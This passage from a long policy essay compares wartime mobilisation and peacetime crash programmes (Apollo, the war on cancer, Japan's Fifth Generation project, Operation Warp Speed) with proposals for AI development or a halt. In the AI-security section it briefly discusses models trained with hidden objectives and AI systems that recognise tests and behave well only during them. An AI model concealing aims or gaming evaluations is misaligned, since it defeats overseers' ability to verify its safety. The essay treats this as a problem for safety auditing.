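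In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) predicts that China will reject any agreement that keeps it permanently in second place, and wants the United States to be ready to threaten trade restrictions to get a mutual agreement. If he is right about China, whether it races may depend on whether it expects the United States to hold back. An openly declared American crash programme could then lead China to start the crash programme that supporters of the American one say it already has.

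## The American war economy of 1940 to 1945 as a model for mobilisation

The Manhattan Project cost 0.4 percent of American GDP in its costliest year, while total military spending was about 37 percent in 1944 and 1945. People who call for a mobilisation over AI usually have the whole war effort in mind. Mobilisation means turning a large part of a national economy to one purpose through public orders, controls and finance. Some people want to mobilise to build AI faster and others to stop or secure it, and these two aims need different wartime measures.

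### How the government turned industry to war

In 1940 officials expected the profits on military orders to persuade companies to build the factories. *The Public Role in Economic Transformation* (Bossie and Mason, 2020) explains that this failed because nobody knew how long the war would last or who would want the factories afterwards, and because manufacturers remembered how abruptly the government had cancelled its orders after the First World War. The government therefore tried several ways of taking over the risk.

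| Measure | How it worked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Tax write-offs | Companies could deduct the cost of a war plant over five years instead of ten or twenty | Covered $6.5 billion of investment, much of which companies would probably have made anyway |
| Emergency Plant Facilities contracts | A company borrowed to build a plant, and the military repaid it over 60 months | Little used, because banks still saw too much risk |
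| Defense Plant Corporation | The government built and owned the plant, and a company ran it | $7.8 billion spent, for about a third of wartime plant and equipment |
| Machine-tool pool | The government paid 30 percent in advance and bought any tool that found no other buyer | Almost $2 billion of orders, of which the government had to store only $23 million |
| Guaranteed bank loans | The armed forces covered most of a bank's loss if a contractor defaulted | $10.3 billion lent, with losses of about 0.06 percent |

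The Defense Plant Corporation, which built factories and leased them to manufacturers, mattered most. Wright Aeronautical, for example, had a contract for 12,000 aircraft engines but no factory large enough to make them. A loan to build one would have ruined Wright if the orders stopped, and if they continued, the government would have paid for a plant that Wright owned. Instead, the corporation built the plant and leased it to Wright for a dollar a year.

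The government had to do more in industries that bore less resemblance to anything that existed before the war. Steel companies made most of their own investments, while the government owned most of the new aircraft plants and nearly the whole synthetic rubber industry. By early 1942, Japan had captured the sources of 97 percent of America's rubber. The Defense Plant Corporation built 51 synthetic rubber plants, and output rose more than thirtyfold by 1945. The government later sold the plants at a small profit.

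After Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941, the government also took control of materials. President Roosevelt created the War Production Board in January 1942 to decide what factories could make, and in February the carmakers built their last civilian cars until 1945. The board at first gave urgent orders a priority rating, which set their place in the queue for metal. The armed services issued so many high ratings that even the top rating no longer guaranteed delivery.

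The Controlled Materials Plan, which came fully into force in July 1943, replaced the queue for materials with fixed allocations. Every quarter the Army, the Navy and a few other agencies told the War Production Board how much steel, copper and aluminium they needed. The board compared the total with the expected supply and gave each agency a fixed amount. The agencies divided their amounts among their main contractors, who passed on shares to their suppliers. An agency that wanted more steel for tanks had to take it from something else. Nearly every weapon needed at least one of the three metals, so by controlling them the board could keep the whole programme within what the country could produce.

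People had so much pay and so few goods to buy that prices would have soared without government intervention. The Office of Price Administration froze most prices in the spring of 1942 and rationed tyres, sugar, petrol and meat. Congress extended the income tax from about 4 million people to more than 40 million, and some 85 million Americans bought war bonds. The taxes and bonds covered part of the cost of the war and took money out of circulation.

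American factories made over 300,000 aircraft, according to Field's *The economic consequences of U.S. mobilization for the Second World War* (2025). Shipyards built about 2,700 Liberty ships, a standard cargo design, and cut the average building time from around eight months to six weeks. Private companies did most of this work under contract. Bossie and Mason put total federal spending at about 40 percent of GDP from 1942 to 1945, with 23 percent going on contracts and only 7 or 8 percent on pay for soldiers and officials.

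### More aircraft, lower productivity

These figures gave rise to the story of a production miracle. Noahpinion's *Book Review* of *Freedom's Forge*, a popular history of wartime industry, points out that the United States out-produced all the other Allies combined while giving a smaller share of its economy to the military than they did. The economist Robert Gordon argues that the war also made the economy permanently more productive. Xconomy's *How a War on Climate Change Could Restore Economic Growth in America* (2016) quotes him as saying of the methods learned in wartime that "people do not forget".

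Alexander Field, an economic historian, disputes the second claim. Wartime prices are a poor guide to output because the government controlled them and was the only buyer of weapons, so he compares manufacturing in 1941 and 1948, which he treats as two peacetime years. His measure is total factor productivity, or output relative to the combined input of labour and capital:

productivity growth = output growth − 0.3 × capital growth − 0.7 × labour growth

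Capital, including the government's plants, grew by 6.75 percent a year, so output had to grow about 2 percentage points a year faster than labour's contribution to keep productivity level. Instead, productivity fell by 1.4 percent a year, or about 9 percent over the seven years, after rising by 3.05 percent a year from 1929 to 1941. *The decline of US manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948* (Field, 2023) finds a steeper fall of 5.1 percent a year from 1941 to 1945.

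Field acknowledges that the output and productivity figures for the war years are less certain. A B-29 bomber cost about three times as much as a B-24. If it was also three times as useful, bomber prices adjusted for quality had not risen, but no market existed to test that. Government statisticians assumed that weapon prices were flat, which made output and productivity look higher.

Workers did get faster at each product they made. Field's explanation is that factories kept changing products, hoarded scarce materials and stopped whenever a part ran out. Much of what people had learned applied only to goods that nobody wanted after 1945. This answers Gordon, since even workers who remembered how to build B-24s had little use for the skill once production ended. Gordon remains unconvinced. The comparison depends on 1941 being close to normal, and Field supports this by noting that barely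 five percent of the period's defence spending came before Pearl Harbor.

Field does not dispute how much the United States produced, and volume mattered more than efficiency for winning the war. But his work gives little support to the claim that an AI mobilisation would pay for itself through lasting gains in manufacturing. The wartime volume was also partly due to idle resources. In 1940 about one American worker in seven was unemployed, and Rockoff (1995), in *From Plowshares to Swords*, finds that putting idle resources to work helped considerably before the country entered the war but much less afterwards. A mobilisation that began with low unemployment would have to take workers from other industries from the start.

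### The research contracts that lasted

Wartime research left a better record. The Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), under Vannevar Bush, signed more than 2,200 contracts with companies and universities, worth over $9 billion in 2022 dollars. That was less than a tenth of what the Defense Plant Corporation spent, adjusted for inflation. The contracts paid for work on radar, mass-produced penicillin, malaria treatments, early computing and the first stage of the atomic bomb project.

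In *America, Jump-Started*, Gross and Sampat (2023) used patents from 1930 to 1970 to trace the effects of wartime contracts from the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD). They divided American invention into clusters, each a single technology in a single county, and measured the share of each cluster's 1940s patents that came from OSRD contracts. Clusters with many contracts and clusters with none had followed similar trends before the war. By 1970, the clusters with the most OSRD work were producing 40 to 50 percent more patents a year than those without any. Doubling a cluster's OSRD share was associated with 20 percent more patenting by 1960 and 30 percent by 1970.

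Wartime research had its largest effects locally. Middlesex County in Massachusetts, the centre of radar research, had ten times as many electronics patents in 1960 as before the war. Later government money helped such places, but that money and the wartime contractors' own patents do not explain the whole effect. New companies and inventors moved in and built on one another's work.

The similar trends before the war make it less likely that OSRD picked places that were about to grow anyway. Some of the gain could still have come at the expense of other counties, although American patenting also pulled ahead of foreign patenting in the technologies OSRD had funded. Patent counts also don't show whether the research solved the problem that officials had set. In *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model*, Gross and Sampat (2020) think several features of OSRD still suit a crisis but warn against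 generalising too far from the war.

OSRD is in at least one respect a better model for AI safety research than the Manhattan Project, because it spread money over many problems and teams, which makes sense when nobody knows which approach will work. But it also helped to create the post-war electronics industry. A similar safety programme would train researchers and start companies, and some of them would probably make AI more capable.

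### Mobilising to build more AI

Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* describes the expansion he expects in American power plants, chip factories and data centres as a mobilisation, and cites wartime borrowing as a precedent for spending on that scale. Epsilon Theory's *World War AI* (2025), an investors' commentary, makes the comparison to warn that institutions may turn to coercion when incentives stop working. It claims that the AI build-out will take a share of GDP that has "only been matched once before".

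As a share of GDP, investment by the largest technology companies is comparable to American spending on wartime factories, but not to spending on the war as a whole. If the Defense Plant Corporation's $7.8 billion was a third of the cost of those factories, the total was around $23 billion over five years, or roughly 2.5 percent of GDP a year. The four largest technology companies planned to invest about 2.2 percent of GDP in 2026. Military spending at its peak was about seventeen times the companies' share.

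As with the Manhattan Project analogy, the case for public money is weaker now that companies are building on their own. Bossie and Mason's argument is stronger on coordination. Data centres need power stations, transmission lines and transformers, and a company may hesitate to expand any one of these until it knows the others will be expanded too. Public guarantees like those of the machine-tool pool could speed up these investments at little cost.

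The wartime powers also have a modern legal form in the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950, during the Korean War. It lets a president make companies fill government orders before others and finance the production of critical goods. A president could therefore use it to direct chips to a state project, or away from one. President Biden used it for a much milder purpose in an executive order of October 2023, which required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

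### Mobilising to stop or secure AI

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute want an international treaty to halt the development of advanced AI. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), their book, calls for an international authority to monitor every cluster of more than eight of 2024's best chips, according to Transformer's *Book Review*. They would ban the publication of research into more powerful AI techniques and enforce the treaty by threatening to bomb data centres that break it.

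*What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, on the book's website, argues that a shutdown is feasible because very few companies can make advanced AI chips, and only the Dutch firm ASML makes a key machine for producing them. Training a leading model took more than 100,000 chips, housed in buildings that satellites can find and that use as much power as a small city. More efficient training methods would weaken this plan, as they would any limit based on large data centres.

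A halt of this kind needs inspectors, export licences and agreements between governments, but not much more production. The economic burden on the public could be small. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, a hostile review, reports the claim that the measures would make little difference to most people's lives. The nearest wartime precedents are the ban on making civilian cars and the Controlled Materials Plan, which steered the whole economy by allocating three metals. Governments could control chips in a similar way, since every large training run needs them.

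But the wartime controls rested on common interests that an AI halt would lack. The carmakers got military orders in return for giving up their customers, whereas a halt would leave AI companies with idle data centres. The War Production Board also had authority over every American factory, while a halt would have to cover rival states. A government that wanted companies to cooperate could offer them paid work on safety, cyber defence and verification devices. Those tasks have few commercial buyers, so the 1940 argument for publicly financing aircraft plants applies to them quite well.

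### Twenty years of calls for climate mobilisation

Climate campaigners have already cited the war economy as a model. Korhonen and Karvinen trace explicit proposals for a climate mobilisation back to 2001. In 2016 the writer Bill McKibben argued that climate change was literally a world war and that the world was losing it.

Delina and Diesendorf (2013), in *Is wartime mobilisation a suitable policy model for rapid national climate mitigation?*, examined wartime changes in several countries to see what governments could reuse. They found useful precedents in finance and labour, but thought the model had severe limitations because wartime governments had bypassed democratic processes. Their plan was a contingency for use after a sudden climate disaster had spurred governments to act, and they did not expect ordinary politics to produce a mobilisation. According to Climate Emergency Declaration's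 *Laurence Delina*, Diesendorf thought public support was almost certain in a defensive war but unlikely for climate action in countries with powerful fossil-fuel interests.

He was largely right about the politics. More than 2,000 national and local governments went on to declare a climate emergency, but none converted its economy as the United States did for the war in 1942. Delina and Diesendorf had written that emissions needed to peak by 2020. Emissions fell that year because of the pandemic and then rose to new records. President Biden invoked the Defense Production Act for heat pumps and solar panels in 2022, but that year's main climate law relied on tax credits and subsidies. Congress cut back many of the credits in 2025, after control of the government had changed.

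The calls for climate mobilisation helped make large public programmes respectable, and solar power and batteries spread quickly without a war economy. But the analogy failed to produce a mobilisation in twenty years, which is a long trial. AI campaigners face a similar obstacle in wealthy companies that would lose from a halt. Their best reason to expect a different result is that a halt would require far less of the public than replacing every boiler and car, though they may have less time to persuade people.

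The analogy also has unpleasant associations. The Breakthrough Institute's *Bold and Fair Climate Mobilization Looks Different from WWII* warns that powerful countries could push unfair burdens onto weaker ones, as the Allies did when they supported French colonial rule in North Africa. It adds that American workers, women and civil rights campaigners often won their wartime gains despite government resistance. An AI treaty written by the few countries with advanced chips could draw the same complaint about unfair burdens from other countries.

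### Starting without an attack and stopping without a surrender

Pearl Harbor united the country, and nothing comparable has happened with AI. Advocates can reply that the mobilisation began earlier. The government created the Defense Plant Corporation in August 1940, and Congress approved a draft the next month. But by Field's count, only one in twelve of the wartime aircraft had been finished before the attack. Factories were already under construction for fear of a coming war when the attack persuaded the country to accept rationing and a ban on new cars.

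Foresight did not always lead to preparation either. *The U.S. Rubber Famine during World War II*, another study by Field, notes that experts had widely foreseen the loss of natural rubber and knew the country could stockpile it, grow a rubber-bearing shrub called guayule, or make synthetic rubber. The United States still ran short in 1942, which hurt productivity and the armed forces.

A diffuse danger is harder still to organise against, because people cannot watch it approach as they can an enemy army. *Climate Code Red* (2013) reconstructs a sceptic's argument that people will not keep up a united sacrifice for more than a few years without an immediate threat, and that by the time climate damage matches that of a world war, it will be too late to prevent the rest. The equivalent fear about AI is that the first undeniable disaster could be one from which humanity does not recover. Yudkowsky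 and Soares think warning shots may come but would help only governments that had prepared for them. Their *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* allows for smaller first steps that keep a shutdown possible, which would be the counterpart of building factories in 1940.

The COVID-19 pandemic partly contradicts the claim that only a war can mobilise a country. In March 2020, Congress passed a relief package of about $2 trillion within two weeks of the president declaring a national emergency, and the government ordered General Motors to make ventilators. Delina (2021) took the response as evidence that vast public efforts were still possible, and Field sees some hope in the rapid development of COVID vaccines, which the government backed through Operation Warp Speed. However, people were already dying in large numbers, so the response shows that governments can act without a human enemy,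 but not that they will act before the harm arrives. Support for restrictions also weakened within a year or two, while a halt on AI might have to last for decades.

A government can misuse emergency powers during an emergency or keep them after it ends. During the war, the American government imprisoned about 120,000 people of Japanese descent, most of them citizens, without charge. But it gave up most of its economic controls soon after the war, because victory had removed the reason for them and both businesses and shoppers wanted them lifted. The War Production Board closed in November 1945, and most price controls were gone by the end of 1946.

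Emergencies without a clear end have lasted much longer. In 1973 a Senate committee found that the United States had been under a declared national emergency since 1933. Congress passed a law in 1976 to make such declarations easier to end, yet the emergency President Carter declared over Iran in 1979 was still in force more than forty years later.

An AI mobilisation would have no surrender to end it, because people could always try again to build the technology it had halted. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that governments already have the power to ban dangerous technologies, but on their book's website they accept that monitoring cannot last forever and that the world will need some other way out. They suggest making people smarter so that they can solve the alignment problem. That might take generations, far longer than any wartime control lasted. A legislature could limit the risk by giving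 each power an expiry date, requiring a fresh vote to renew it, and keeping control over chips separate from control over speech. But expiry dates would also give the companies under control regular chances to lobby for an early end.

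## Peacetime crash programmes that worked and that failed

People who want a crash programme usually name it after the atomic bomb or the Moon landing, because both reached their goals. They rarely cite failures such as the Synthetic Fuels Corporation, which Congress created in 1980 to develop substitutes for oil and which closed in 1986. This leads to selection bias. Someone who studies only the successes may conclude that large budgets and presidential backing caused them. Testing that conclusion requires looking for failures that had the same advantages.

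The Apollo programme landed people on the Moon, and Operation Warp Speed helped to produce COVID-19 vaccines in under a year. President Nixon's war on cancer and Japan's Fifth Generation computer project also had public money and official backing, but neither delivered what its founders promised.

Large projects in general have a poor record. *How Big Things Get Done* (2023), by the Oxford researcher Bent Flyvbjerg and the journalist Dan Gardner, reports that nearly 48 percent of the projects in its database finished on budget and 8.5 percent finished both on budget and on time. Only 0.5 percent also delivered the expected benefits. A crash programme spends extra money to save time, so going over budget is forgivable as long as the programme delivers the expected benefits.

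The risk of cost overruns varies greatly with what people are building. In *Towards a Theory of Modular Natives*, Flyvbjerg, Budzier and Christodoulou (2026) compared the costs of 11,011 projects with the estimates at the time of the decision to build. Solar farms overran by 1 percent on average, aerospace projects by 60 percent, IT projects by 73 percent and nuclear power plants by 120 percent. They attribute the difference to repetition, since a solar farm repeats one small standard unit while most nuclear plants are one-offs. Fewer than one in five IT projects overran by more than half, so a few very large overruns must account for much of the IT average. An AI data centre full of identical racks shares some of a solar farm's repetition, but alignment research does not, and nobody could write a credible first estimate of its cost.

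### Apollo

In May 1961, weeks after the Soviet Union put the first person in space, President Kennedy asked Congress to fund a Moon landing before the end of the decade. NASA had been studying the idea since 1959 and could quickly tell him it was feasible. The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?* puts the bill at $25.8 billion, or about $309 billion in 2025 dollars. That was fairly close to NASA's first estimate of about $20 billion, partly because its administrator, James Webb, had raised the early estimates as far as he could.

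Apollo spending peaked in 1966, three years before the first landing. That year the programme took 0.4 percent of GDP and 2.2 percent of federal spending, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (2009). The much higher figures in circulation count all of NASA, which took 5.3 percent of the federal budget in 1965. Berg and Ho's estimate of an Apollo-sized AI project used about 0.8 percent of GDP, which is closer to NASA's share than to Apollo's. Counted alone, Apollo at its peak was no larger relative to the economy than the Manhattan Project.

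At its height Apollo employed 390,000 people in industry, 33,000 at NASA and 10,000 in universities, according to *Apollo Expeditions to the Moon*. NASA spent between 80 and 90 percent of its budget on contracts. Samuel Phillips, an Air Force general who had run the Minuteman missile programme, headed a central office with authority over everything from design to spare parts. His managers treated cost, schedule and reliability as linked. Kennedy had fixed the schedule and astronauts' lives depended on reliability, so they had to let costs rise when the three conflicted.

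NASA also funded enough in-house expertise to check its contractors' work. *The Program Management Concept*, part of a NASA history, describes how Wernher von Braun's engineers took apart each Saturn second stage that North American Aviation delivered. This slowed production almost to a halt, and Webb told them to trust American industry. At a meeting about it, one engineer pulled out a rag and said they were finding things like it inside the stages. They settled on a rule that 10 percent of NASA's funding would go to in-house expertise and checks on contractors.

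NASA investigated the main unknowns before it risked a crew. Some scientists feared that astronauts would sink into the lunar surface, so the agency sent 21 robotic missions in seven years to photograph the Moon, map it and practise landing. Dreier (2026), in *3 charts that show how Artemis compares to Apollo*, argues that the early surge in funding mattered more than the total, because it let engineers work on the hard problems first. Artemis, the current American Moon programme, has had about $6 billion a year with no comparable surge, and Dreier expected its first landing in 2028, eleven years after the programme began.

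Apollo was less popular than people now remember. *Public opinion polls and perceptions of US human spaceflight* (Launius, 2003) found that throughout the 1960s most Americans thought it was not worth the cost, except in a poll at the time of the first landing in July 1969, when 53 percent thought it was. By April 1970, according to The New Atlantis, 56 percent said it had not been worth the money. The programme survived because Webb kept the support of Congress and President Johnson, and because contracts all over the country gave it a constituency. *Gearing Up for Project Apollo*, from the same NASA history, adds that Webb sometimes presented it as a tribute to the murdered Kennedy.

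That support did not last long after the landing. NASA cancelled the last three planned missions, and the final crew left the Moon in December 1972. According to the next year's budget proposal, Apollo had met its objectives and needed no more money. The combined workforce, which had already shrunk by 190,000 before the first landing, was down to 126,000 by 1974. Winding down was reasonable for a race to one destination, but it would be a bad model for AI safety, because developers would need to check each new generation of AI systems.

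### The war on cancer

In January 1971 Nixon asked Congress to fight cancer with the "concentrated effort that split the atom and took man to the moon". He wanted to copy Apollo's organisation as well as its budget. In his *Statement Urging Congressional Action To Implement a National Cancer Program* (Nixon, 1971), he argued that money alone would not be enough, and proposed a separately funded programme whose director would answer to the president. He signed the National Cancer Act that December. Its aim, according to Memorial Sloan Kettering's *Mission Possible?*, was to eradicate the disease.

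Some scientists objected to the comparison at the time. Sol Spiegelman, a cancer researcher at Columbia University, likened an all-out effort to trying to reach the Moon without knowing Newton's laws of gravity. Nobody understood how a normal cell became cancerous, and cancer turned out to be many diseases with different causes. The government had already spent years on a directed search for viruses that might cause most human cancers, and the new money expanded it. Viruses turned out not to cause most human cancers, although studying tumour viruses helped biologists discover the genes that drive cancer.

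For twenty years the results looked like failure. Jemal, Ward and Thun (2010), in *Declining Death Rates Reflect Progress against Cancer*, used death rates adjusted for the ageing of the population:

| Deaths from cancer per 100,000 Americans | 1970 | Peak | 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 249.3 | 279.8 (1990) | 221.1 |
| Women | 163.0 | 175.3 (1991) | 153.7 |

The decline has continued, reaching 34 percent since 1991 according to AACI, an association of American cancer centres. AACI credits federal research funding, from which its members benefit. Changes in smoking habits explain much of both the rise and the fall, and earlier detection and better treatment explain much of the rest. Research contributed to all of these, but no one can say how much of the decline would have happened without the 1971 Act.

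Spending on the war on cancer lasted, whereas Apollo's collapsed. Nixon's budget for 1972 requested $232 million, and he then added $100 million, according to the Richard Nixon Foundation's *War On Cancer*. The National Cancer Institute received $7.2 billion in 2024, about three times that total after general inflation. The war on cancer therefore failed as a crash programme but was a moderate success as a long public investment in research. Death rates took two decades to start falling, so people who expect superintelligence within a few years cannot take much comfort from that success.

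### Japan's Fifth Generation project

The closest precedent in subject matter is a national AI programme that Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry launched in 1982. The ministry set up an institute in Tokyo, staffed largely by engineers on loan from the big electronics companies, and gave it ten years to build a new kind of computer. Programmers would give the machine facts and logical rules, and many processors would derive the conclusions in parallel. The planners hoped for computers that could hold a conversation and reason like an expert. One early target was machine translation with a vocabulary of 100,000 words and 90 percent accuracy.

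The project also aimed to build machines that could make between 100 million and a billion logical inferences a second, when existing machines could make perhaps 10,000 to 100,000. The fastest prototypes peaked at a little over 100 million. But ordinary workstations had improved so much by then that few people needed special hardware, and the project never produced the computer that could translate and converse. In June 1992 The New York Times reported that the government had spent more than $400 million and was offering the software free to anyone.

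The project failed despite having a clear test, because the test measured the wrong thing. Inferences per second measured how fast the machine could follow rules, but the obstacle to machine intelligence was that nobody could write down enough of the right rules. The ministry had also committed itself to logic programming for a decade. Later advances in translation and conversation came from systems that learned from large amounts of data, an approach the project had largely ignored.

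The greatest effect of Japan's Fifth Generation computer project may have been abroad. Fear of a Japanese lead helped to persuade Britain to start its Alvey programme and the American defence research agency to start the Strategic Computing Initiative. The American programme spent about $1 billion over ten years and, like the Japanese one, did not produce machine intelligence. Japan was seriously pursuing its goal, unlike Germany with the atomic bomb after 1942, but its rivals were still racing against a programme that would not succeed.

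### Operation Warp Speed

On 15 May 2020 the American government announced Operation Warp Speed, which aimed to deliver 300 million doses of a COVID-19 vaccine, with the first available by January 2021. The fastest vaccine until then, for mumps, had taken about four years. Companies normally finish their trials before they build production lines, because most candidates fail. Warp Speed paid them to do both at once. The vaccines still went through trials with tens of thousands of volunteers. If one failed, the government would lose the money it had spent on doses, but the public would not have received an unsafe product.

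Officials backed six main candidates, two from each of three technologies, so that the programme could still succeed if one technology had a flaw. Pfizer and its German partner BioNTech paid for their own development. Pfizer got a $1.95 billion order for 100 million doses, but would be paid only for doses it delivered after authorisation. Moderna received nearly $1 billion towards development and about $1.5 billion for its first 100 million doses. By the end of the year the programme had committed well over $10 billion.

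Backing several candidates raises the chance that at least one works. If each has an independent chance *s* of success, the chance of at least one success among *n* is

1 − (1 − *s*)ⁿ

If six candidates each had an independent 40 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one would succeed was about 95 percent. The true figure was probably lower, because all six targeted the same protein on the virus and their chances were therefore linked.

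The Food and Drug Administration authorised Pfizer's vaccine on 11 December and Moderna's a week later, seven months after the announcement. It authorised Johnson & Johnson's in February 2021 and Novavax's in July 2022, but never authorised the other two. Giving people the doses went less well. Officials had hoped to vaccinate 20 million people by the end of 2020, but only about 3 million had received a first dose by then.

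Warp Speed was only one reason the vaccines arrived quickly. Britain authorised the Pfizer vaccine nine days before the United States did, and other countries developed vaccines of their own. The American purchases probably sped up mass production more than discovery, much of which had already happened. Researchers had learned from work on two earlier coronaviruses which protein to target and how to hold it in the right shape, and had spent decades on the messenger-RNA method that Pfizer and Moderna used.

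### What separated the successes from the failures

All four programmes had a government's money and prestige behind them, so these cannot explain why some worked and others failed. American energy research after the 1973 oil crisis is a useful fifth case. The Congressional Research Service estimates that it cost $118 billion over 35 years in 2008 dollars, more than Apollo's $98 billion.

| Programme | Was the basic science ready? | Was there a clear test? | What did the state pay for? |
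|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | Mostly | Yes: a crew lands and returns | Hardware, under close direction |
| War on cancer | No | Only death rates, over decades | Research |
| Fifth Generation | No | For speed, but not for intelligence | Research along one route |
| Warp Speed | Mostly | Yes: large clinical trials | Doses and factories, with some development |
| Energy research | For some technologies | No: several conflicting goals | Research and demonstration plants |

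The Congressional Research Service emphasises two differences between the Manhattan and Apollo programmes and federal energy research. Manhattan and Apollo each responded to a perceived threat with a single concrete goal, while energy officials wanted diverse supplies, commercial success and a cleaner environment, and these aims sometimes conflicted. The government was also the only customer for the bomb and the Moon rocket, whereas energy technologies had to win private buyers. Operation Warp Speed dealt with the customer problem by having the government buy vaccines that private companies had developed.

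Buying results seems to matter less than the other two conditions. NASA directed its contractors down to the individual part and still reached the Moon. A government can buy a result only if it can recognise one, so it needs a clear test first. Scientific American's *Why we need to stop comparing every Big Science project* adds that the atomic bomb and Apollo were mostly engineering. It compares a project to map the brain to the small-scale nuclear physics of the 1930s, which nobody could have usefully organised as a crash programme.

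People did judge beforehand whether the science was ready for a crash programme. In 1961 NASA could list the remaining problems and say how it would test a solution to each. Spiegelman saw in 1971 that cancer researchers could not do the same. An advocate of crash programmes could still object, with some force, that the science always looks ready in hindsight. In 1961 the United States had put one man in space for fifteen minutes, and no company had brought a messenger-RNA vaccine to market before 2020.

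Five cases are too few to establish a rule, and they are a biased sample because all of them are famous. Success at a task also does not show that the task was worth doing. The 1976 swine flu programme produced a working vaccine on a tight schedule, but the expected pandemic did not occur.

### The parts of AI safety a state could buy

Several proposals have borrowed these names. In 2021 the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, an American panel of former officials, proposed an "Apollo Program for Biodefense" that would cost $10 billion a year for ten years and end the threat of pandemics by 2030. No single test could show that this aim had been met, but many parts of it can be tested, such as how much a mask filters or whether a vaccine works. The work is more urgent if AI helps people to design pathogens. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues,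 2026), a report on a RAND exercise, lists better biological surveillance and early warning among the capabilities the government could build.

A Warp Speed for AI security could also work. Suppose a government wants to stop spies from copying a model's weights, and the weights fill 2 terabytes. It could order a device that sits on every cable leaving the building and lets out no more than 100 kilobytes a second, which is enough text for a research site with a few hundred users. The time a thief would need to send the weights out is their size divided by that rate:

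2 × 10¹² bytes ÷ 10⁵ bytes per second = 2 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 231 days

The government could fund three competing designs and promise to buy fifty installations of any design that passed a security test. In the test, government hackers, helped by a planted insider, would spend six months trying to get a dummy file of the same size out of the building. The government could pay for factory space before the test ended, as Operation Warp Speed did for vaccines, and would lose only money if a design failed.

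The contract would have to cover data carried out on drives as well as data sent over cables. A site serving millions of customers would need a far higher limit and would get much less protection. Unlike a virus in a vaccine trial, spies would study the device and look for a way round it, so the government would have to keep paying for new attacks to test it. Still, an official can check the result of every step.

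Suppose the same government offers $10 billion for a training method that will leave a superintelligence with no hidden aims. The decisive test would be to build the superintelligence, but if the method had failed, it might be too late to correct the mistake. Officials would have to test the method on weaker models. In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it, and three succeeded. A state could use similar tests to buy auditing tools, paying according to the share of planted aims that they find.

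That would be a useful purchase, but it would not settle whether the training method works. Say that each of six methods has a 20 percent chance of really working, and that the test passes every method that works but also wrongly passes a fraction *f* of those that do not. The chance that a method which passes really works is then

0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.8*f*)

Suppose one in five candidate safety methods works, and every method that works passes its test. If 5 percent of the methods that don't work also pass, a method that passes has an 83 percent chance of working. If 50 percent of them pass, the chance is only 33 percent. Regulators can keep this false-pass rate low for vaccines because they know how to design the trials. Nobody knows the rate for an AI system capable enough to recognise a test and behave well during it. Funding twelve methods instead of six would produce more passes without making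 any of them more trustworthy.

A purchase contract could do harm, because companies would optimise for the test, as the Fifth Generation engineers optimised for inferences per second. Public money for alignment would do more good if it were spread over many teams, as OSRD spread its wartime research money, and if a good share went to people studying how tests go wrong. This approach is closer to the war on cancer than to Apollo. It might also be slow, which is a reason to gain time by other means rather than to set a deadline.

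### RAND's "Two Moonshots" exercise

RAND has used a game to test how people might respond to an apparent crash programme for AGI. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of the game, in which participants advised an imaginary American president. At the start, intelligence agencies reported that China's Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within twelve months. In the second turn, a leading American company said it had crossed a threshold that it considered AGI and asked for direct government support.

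Participants often recommended capital investment and looser energy regulation, and their ideas included giving AI companies access to sensitive or even classified data. Those more worried about falling behind China wanted to speed up American AI work or hinder China's, while those more worried about the danger to humanity were willing to give up some of the American lead in return for an understanding with China.

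Participants found it hard to judge whether the technical claims were true. China's schedule was based on AGI being a year away, and the company's request was based on AGI having already arrived. Participants also disagreed about what AGI meant, how long they had to act, and whether the first country to reach it would keep its advantage. Those who expected a lasting advantage favoured more aggressive measures, which would require the government to bypass its normal procedures. They were therefore most inclined to skip the checks when a mistaken belief would do the most damage, as one did during the missile gap.

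Six runs of a game are weak evidence of what a real government would do. The sessions lasted about two hours, according to Girven, who works on the exercises at RAND, while a real cabinet would have days and could call in experts. The scenario also made $200 billion look more decisive than it is, since the four largest American technology companies planned to invest more than three times that in 2026. But whatever the scenario's merits, the participants' wish for officials who could assess such claims quickly seems sound, and NASA's 10 percent rule paid for the same kind of expertise.

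## International control of nuclear technology, from the Baruch Plan to inspections

A government can start a crash programme alone, but it needs its rivals' agreement to limit a dangerous technology worldwide. In 1946 the United States proposed that an international authority should own the dangerous parts of the nuclear industry everywhere. The Soviet Union refused, and by 1959 the two countries had more than 10,000 nuclear weapons between them. Between 1957 and 1997, governments built a more modest system of promises and inspections, which has done better. Advocates of an international agreement on AI have borrowed from both the 1946 proposal and the later system.

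### The Acheson-Lilienthal Report

In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Churchill and Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb and open talks on controlling it. Neither man agreed, and Roosevelt began to wonder whether Bohr was a security risk. After Hiroshima the idea quickly became respectable. In December 1945 Stalin agreed to a United Nations commission on atomic energy, and the State Department set up a committee under Dean Acheson, one of its senior officials, to work out an American proposal. David Lilienthal, who ran a federal power agency, led the committee's consultants. Robert Oppenheimer was the main author of their report, which the committee finished in March 1946.

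The consultants saw "no prospect for security against atomic warfare" in a ban that relied on inspectors and police methods, according to a passage quoted in HistoryCentral's *Baruch Plan For Atomic Controls Announced*. A reactor that generates power also makes plutonium, so inspectors would have to judge what a government meant to do with a plant it was allowed to own. The report proposed forbidding governments to own such plants. If only an international body could enrich uranium, any national enrichment plant would be a violation, whatever its stated purpose.

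That body, the Atomic Development Authority, would own the world's uranium and thorium mines, its enrichment plants and its most dangerous reactors. It would also do its own research, including on weapons, because the consultants thought an agency that only enforced rules would not know enough to recognise a new threat. Countries could run licensed power stations on fuel that the authority had "denatured" to make it useless for bombs. The authority would spread its plants across several countries so that no one country would have them all if the arrangement collapsed and governments seized what was on their soil.

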